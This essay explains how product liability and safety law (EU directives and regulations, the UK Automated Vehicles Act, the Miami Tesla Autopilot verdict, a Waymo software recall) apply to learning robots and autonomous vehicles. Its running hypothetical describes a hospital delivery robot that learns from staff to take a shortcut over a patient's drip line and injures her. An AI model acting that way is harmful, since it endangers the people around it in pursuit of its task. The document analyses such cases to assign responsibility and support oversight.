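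Two defences matter for robot makers. A maker can argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but this fails if the cause was software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the maker's control. A maker can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence fails if the maker's own engineers missed a fault that others could have found. Member states may keep existing laws that deny makers this defence, or deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

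### A harmful shortcut learned on the ward

Suppose a hospital buys a robot in March 2027 that keeps learning as it works. By September it has learned from night staff that cables are safe to cross, and one night it takes a shortcut over a patient's drip line. Her claim against the maker might go like this:

1. **Damage.** Her injury qualifies, including any medically recognised psychological harm. The hospital couldn't use the directive to claim for a broken drip stand, because it excludes property that people use only for professional purposes.
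2. **Evidence.** Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant logs and saved versions of the policy. It can also require the maker to present them in a form she can understand. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
3. **Defect.** She argues that patients are entitled to expect a hospital robot not to learn to drive over their drip lines. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that one is likely, and the court must then presume it. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.
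4. **The robot was safe when sold.** The maker can't rely on this, because the fault is in software that it could have updated.
5. **Nobody could have discovered the fault.** The maker would have to prove that no known method could have revealed it by September. But engineers could have taken each new version of the policy and run it on recorded corridor scenes with tubing added.
6. **The night staff taught it.** Their part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

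The maker would probably have to pay compensation. This prediction is based on the directive's text, since no court has yet applied the directive to a learning robot. The maker might have to pay even for a blameless first accident with a new kind of tubing.

The hospital is not a manufacturer, so a patient who wants to sue it for poor staffing or training generally has to use national law, which often means proving negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

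The law can treat a hospital as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and puts the result into service. Retraining the robot on its own recordings, without the maker's consent, might be enough. If the maker offers retraining as a service, it has authorised the change and will find it hard to argue that the result was outside its control.

The rules on evidence require a maker to disclose only the evidence it has, so the maker of a robot that keeps no log has little to disclose. Product safety law partly fills this gap by requiring some machines to keep records.

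### Safety rules before the sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 without national legislation, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment. The regulation's definition of machinery covers an assembly of linked parts with a drive system and a specific application, which fits the delivery robot. Most road vehicles come under other laws.

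The regulation has special rules for control systems whose behaviour or logic evolves by itself. The maker must design them so that:

- the machine doesn't act outside its defined task and movement space
- safety software records data about its safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

The first rule in effect requires an operating domain. The second rule may not help every patient. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, but if she sues in the second year, the data may no longer exist.

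Other requirements apply to robots whether or not they learn. Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping. An emergency stop must work quickly "without creating additional risks". A robot that stops in a fire doorway whenever the Wi-Fi fails would arguably break the rule about lost connections.

An independent body must also assess six categories of higher-risk machinery and parts. According to a European Parliament summary, one category is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. Designers can avoid this assessment by keeping learned software out of the brakes and the runtime supervisor, which is good practice anyway. But the robot's choice of route is what endangers the drip line. If the route planner doesn't count as a safety component, the robot may reach the ward without an independent assessor examining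 the software most likely to hurt the patient.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, such as keeping logs and assigning competent people to oversee the systems. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

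### Naming the responsible company in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for a self-driving car before the car enters service. The government can authorise a vehicle only if a company, typically its manufacturer or software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the conditions of its authorisation. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

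While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must still take over if the car gives proper warning. If nobody in the car has this role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving car, so victims don't have to wait while companies argue about whose software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

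Reed and colleagues note that the Act also requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the comparison behind Waymo's crash figures, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Reed and colleagues suggest a similar standard for AI in general, under which a system should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Courts could then hear evidence from people who do the same job. But a robot may be safer than porters overall and still make mistakes that no porter would make. The delivery robot may pass if the court compares accident rates, but it fails if the court asks what a careful porter would have done on seeing the drip line. Legislators who adopt a human standard need to decide which comparison applies.

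A hospital robot isn't a road vehicle, so the Act doesn't apply to it. But a hospital could copy the idea in its purchase contract by naming the company responsible for the robot's driving and requiring proof of insurance.

### The Miami verdict against Tesla

One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

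In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million, according to the Associated Press story *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (Michigan Public, 2025).

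The victims' lawyers accepted that McGee had been negligent. They argued that the car was also defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

- geofencing, to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
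- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Florida courts can ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Either way, they judge the product by what was technically known when the company made it. The Chamber, which wrote in support of Tesla with three other business groups, says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

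That argument is serious for the third feature, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road can also brake unnecessarily. It is weaker against geofencing, which limits where a system works and wouldn't have required the car to recognise anything new. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected it to warn him and brake. A company that lets people use a system outside its operating domain can foresee that some will rely on it there.

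Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2026 it was still urging that court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness for the crash, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

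Even if the appeal fails, the final sum may be smaller. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would cut them to about $129 million and the total to $172 million. The victims say the limit is three times the full compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

Under the new EU directive, a court that found the car defective could have made Tesla pay the victims the full $129 million, because a driver's fault doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes other people. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive gives victims only compensation, not punitive damages.

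The case also shows why rules on evidence matter. Tesla repeatedly denied having certain data from the seconds before the crash, until the victims' expert found it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In Europe, if a manufacturer failed to disclose such evidence after a court order, the court would presume that its product was defective, so victims would depend less on finding a skilled expert.

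### A recall before anyone sues

Product law can also act before anyone is hurt. In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars because they might enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The recall report that it filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
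|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After April 20 | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Its safety board decided on a recall |
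| June 16–29 | Waymo updated the software on all the cars |

According to the report, the software may sometimes have failed to recognise a construction zone, and may sometimes have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second problem is a fault in the car's priorities, like that of a delivery robot that gives too much weight to avoiding beds and too little to avoiding tubing.

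Waymo put the share of cars with the defect at 100%. A batch of bad bolts affects only some of a factory's cars, but a software fault affects every car running that software. The cars can also all receive the same repair, and nobody had to take one to a garage. NHTSA's letter to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), confirms the number of cars and the defect, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* also describes cars passing the closure signs.

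The recall put the defect on public record and committed Waymo to a remedy, without anyone having to prove that an engineer was careless or wait for an injury. It didn't guarantee that the remedy would work, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways after further trouble with construction zones. Hospitals that use delivery robots could arrange something similar by requiring makers to tell every customer when any customer reports a fault.

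### Electronic persons

Lawmakers have also considered making robots themselves liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" who would be responsible for repairing damage they cause. The idea has some precedent, since companies aren't human either but can own property, buy insurance and be sued.

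More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to giving robots legal status in a 2018 open letter, mainly because they worried that manufacturers would escape responsibility. A robot owns nothing, so someone has to set up a fund to pay for the harm it causes. If a delivery robot's fund holds €50,000 and a patient's injury costs €200,000, she either loses €150,000 or sues the maker for the rest. If she can sue the maker, the robot's legal status gives her little that ordinary insurance couldn't.

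The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The Product Liability Directive treats the robot and its software as products, and only people and organisations can owe compensation for damage they cause.

### When regulation depends on foresight

Reed and colleagues argue that autonomy weakens three assumptions behind much regulation: that organisations can identify and control the risks of what they do, that people make the decisions, and that those people can explain what went wrong. If a system works out its own way to reach a goal, its users may be unable to do any of these things.

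Knowledge and control also become separated along the supply chain. The developer of the delivery robot's navigation model may know its typical failures but has never seen the hospital. The robot's maker adapts the model without knowing everything the developer knows. The hospital understands the software least of the three, although it knows its own wards best. Yet many regulations place the main duties on the user, which here is the hospital.

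Such rules can even reward ignorance. A hospital that monitors its robots closely collects proof that it knew about the dragged cable, while one that rarely checks them can plausibly say it didn't. Reed and colleagues expect organisations to prefer not knowing about a problem when they would learn of it too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible.

However, regulators have not generally accepted autonomy as an excuse. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result. Rules that require a result, such as not discriminating, are harder to escape this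 way than rules that require reasonable care.

Even a duty to achieve a result can become closer to a duty of diligence in practice. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance.

Their argument is strongest for general-purpose software agents, which are their main subject. They say that rules for self-driving vehicles rely on testing and certification before use, and that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them. The argument has less force against physical limits such as a speed cap, which an inspector can check by measurement, and against strict liability, because a patient who sues over a defect needn't show that anyone foresaw it. Under strict liability, foresight matters mainly when a maker argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, so it would matter little in countries that don't allow this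 defence.

Reed and colleagues want regulators to bring suppliers into the system, and to give human reviewers live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend an AI system. A hospital can do much of this without waiting for new laws. It can refuse to buy a robot unless the maker passes on the model developer's list of known failures, and it can give the night supervisor a switch that stops the whole fleet.

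### Does strict liability discourage useful robots?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls verdicts like the one in Miami an "innovation tax". If adding one safety feature exposes a company to claims that it should have added more, the company may decide to add none. The Chamber speaks for businesses that could face such claims, but the concern is reasonable, since a useful robot can't protect people if companies are afraid to sell it.

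The size of the tax depends on what makers expect to pay. One €20,000 injury in a million deliveries adds two cents to the cost of each, which is trivial for a robot that saves staff several minutes a trip. If makers expected a verdict like Miami's $243 million for each such accident, they would have to add $243 per delivery, and hospitals would go back to using porters. But about 82% of the Miami award was punitive damages, which don't follow from strict liability. The verdict therefore better supports the claim that large, unpredictable punishments discourage companies than the claim that compensation for defects does.

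Another problem arises when the law treats robots and people differently. Suppose careful porters pull out five drip lines in a million trips and the robot pulls out one. If the porters weren't negligent, the hospital may owe their five patients nothing, while the robot's maker has to compensate the robot's one patient. Liability then adds a cost only to the safer option. At two cents a delivery, this wouldn't change any hospital's decision, but it could matter for robotaxis, whose accidents can kill. Legislators could reduce the difference by applying the same compensation rules whether a person or a machine was driving.

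Makers also fear costs they can't predict, but insurance and contracts can help. The maker and the hospital can agree beforehand on who will pay if night staff teach the robot bad habits. Under the EU directive, though, their contract can't reduce what the maker owes the patient.
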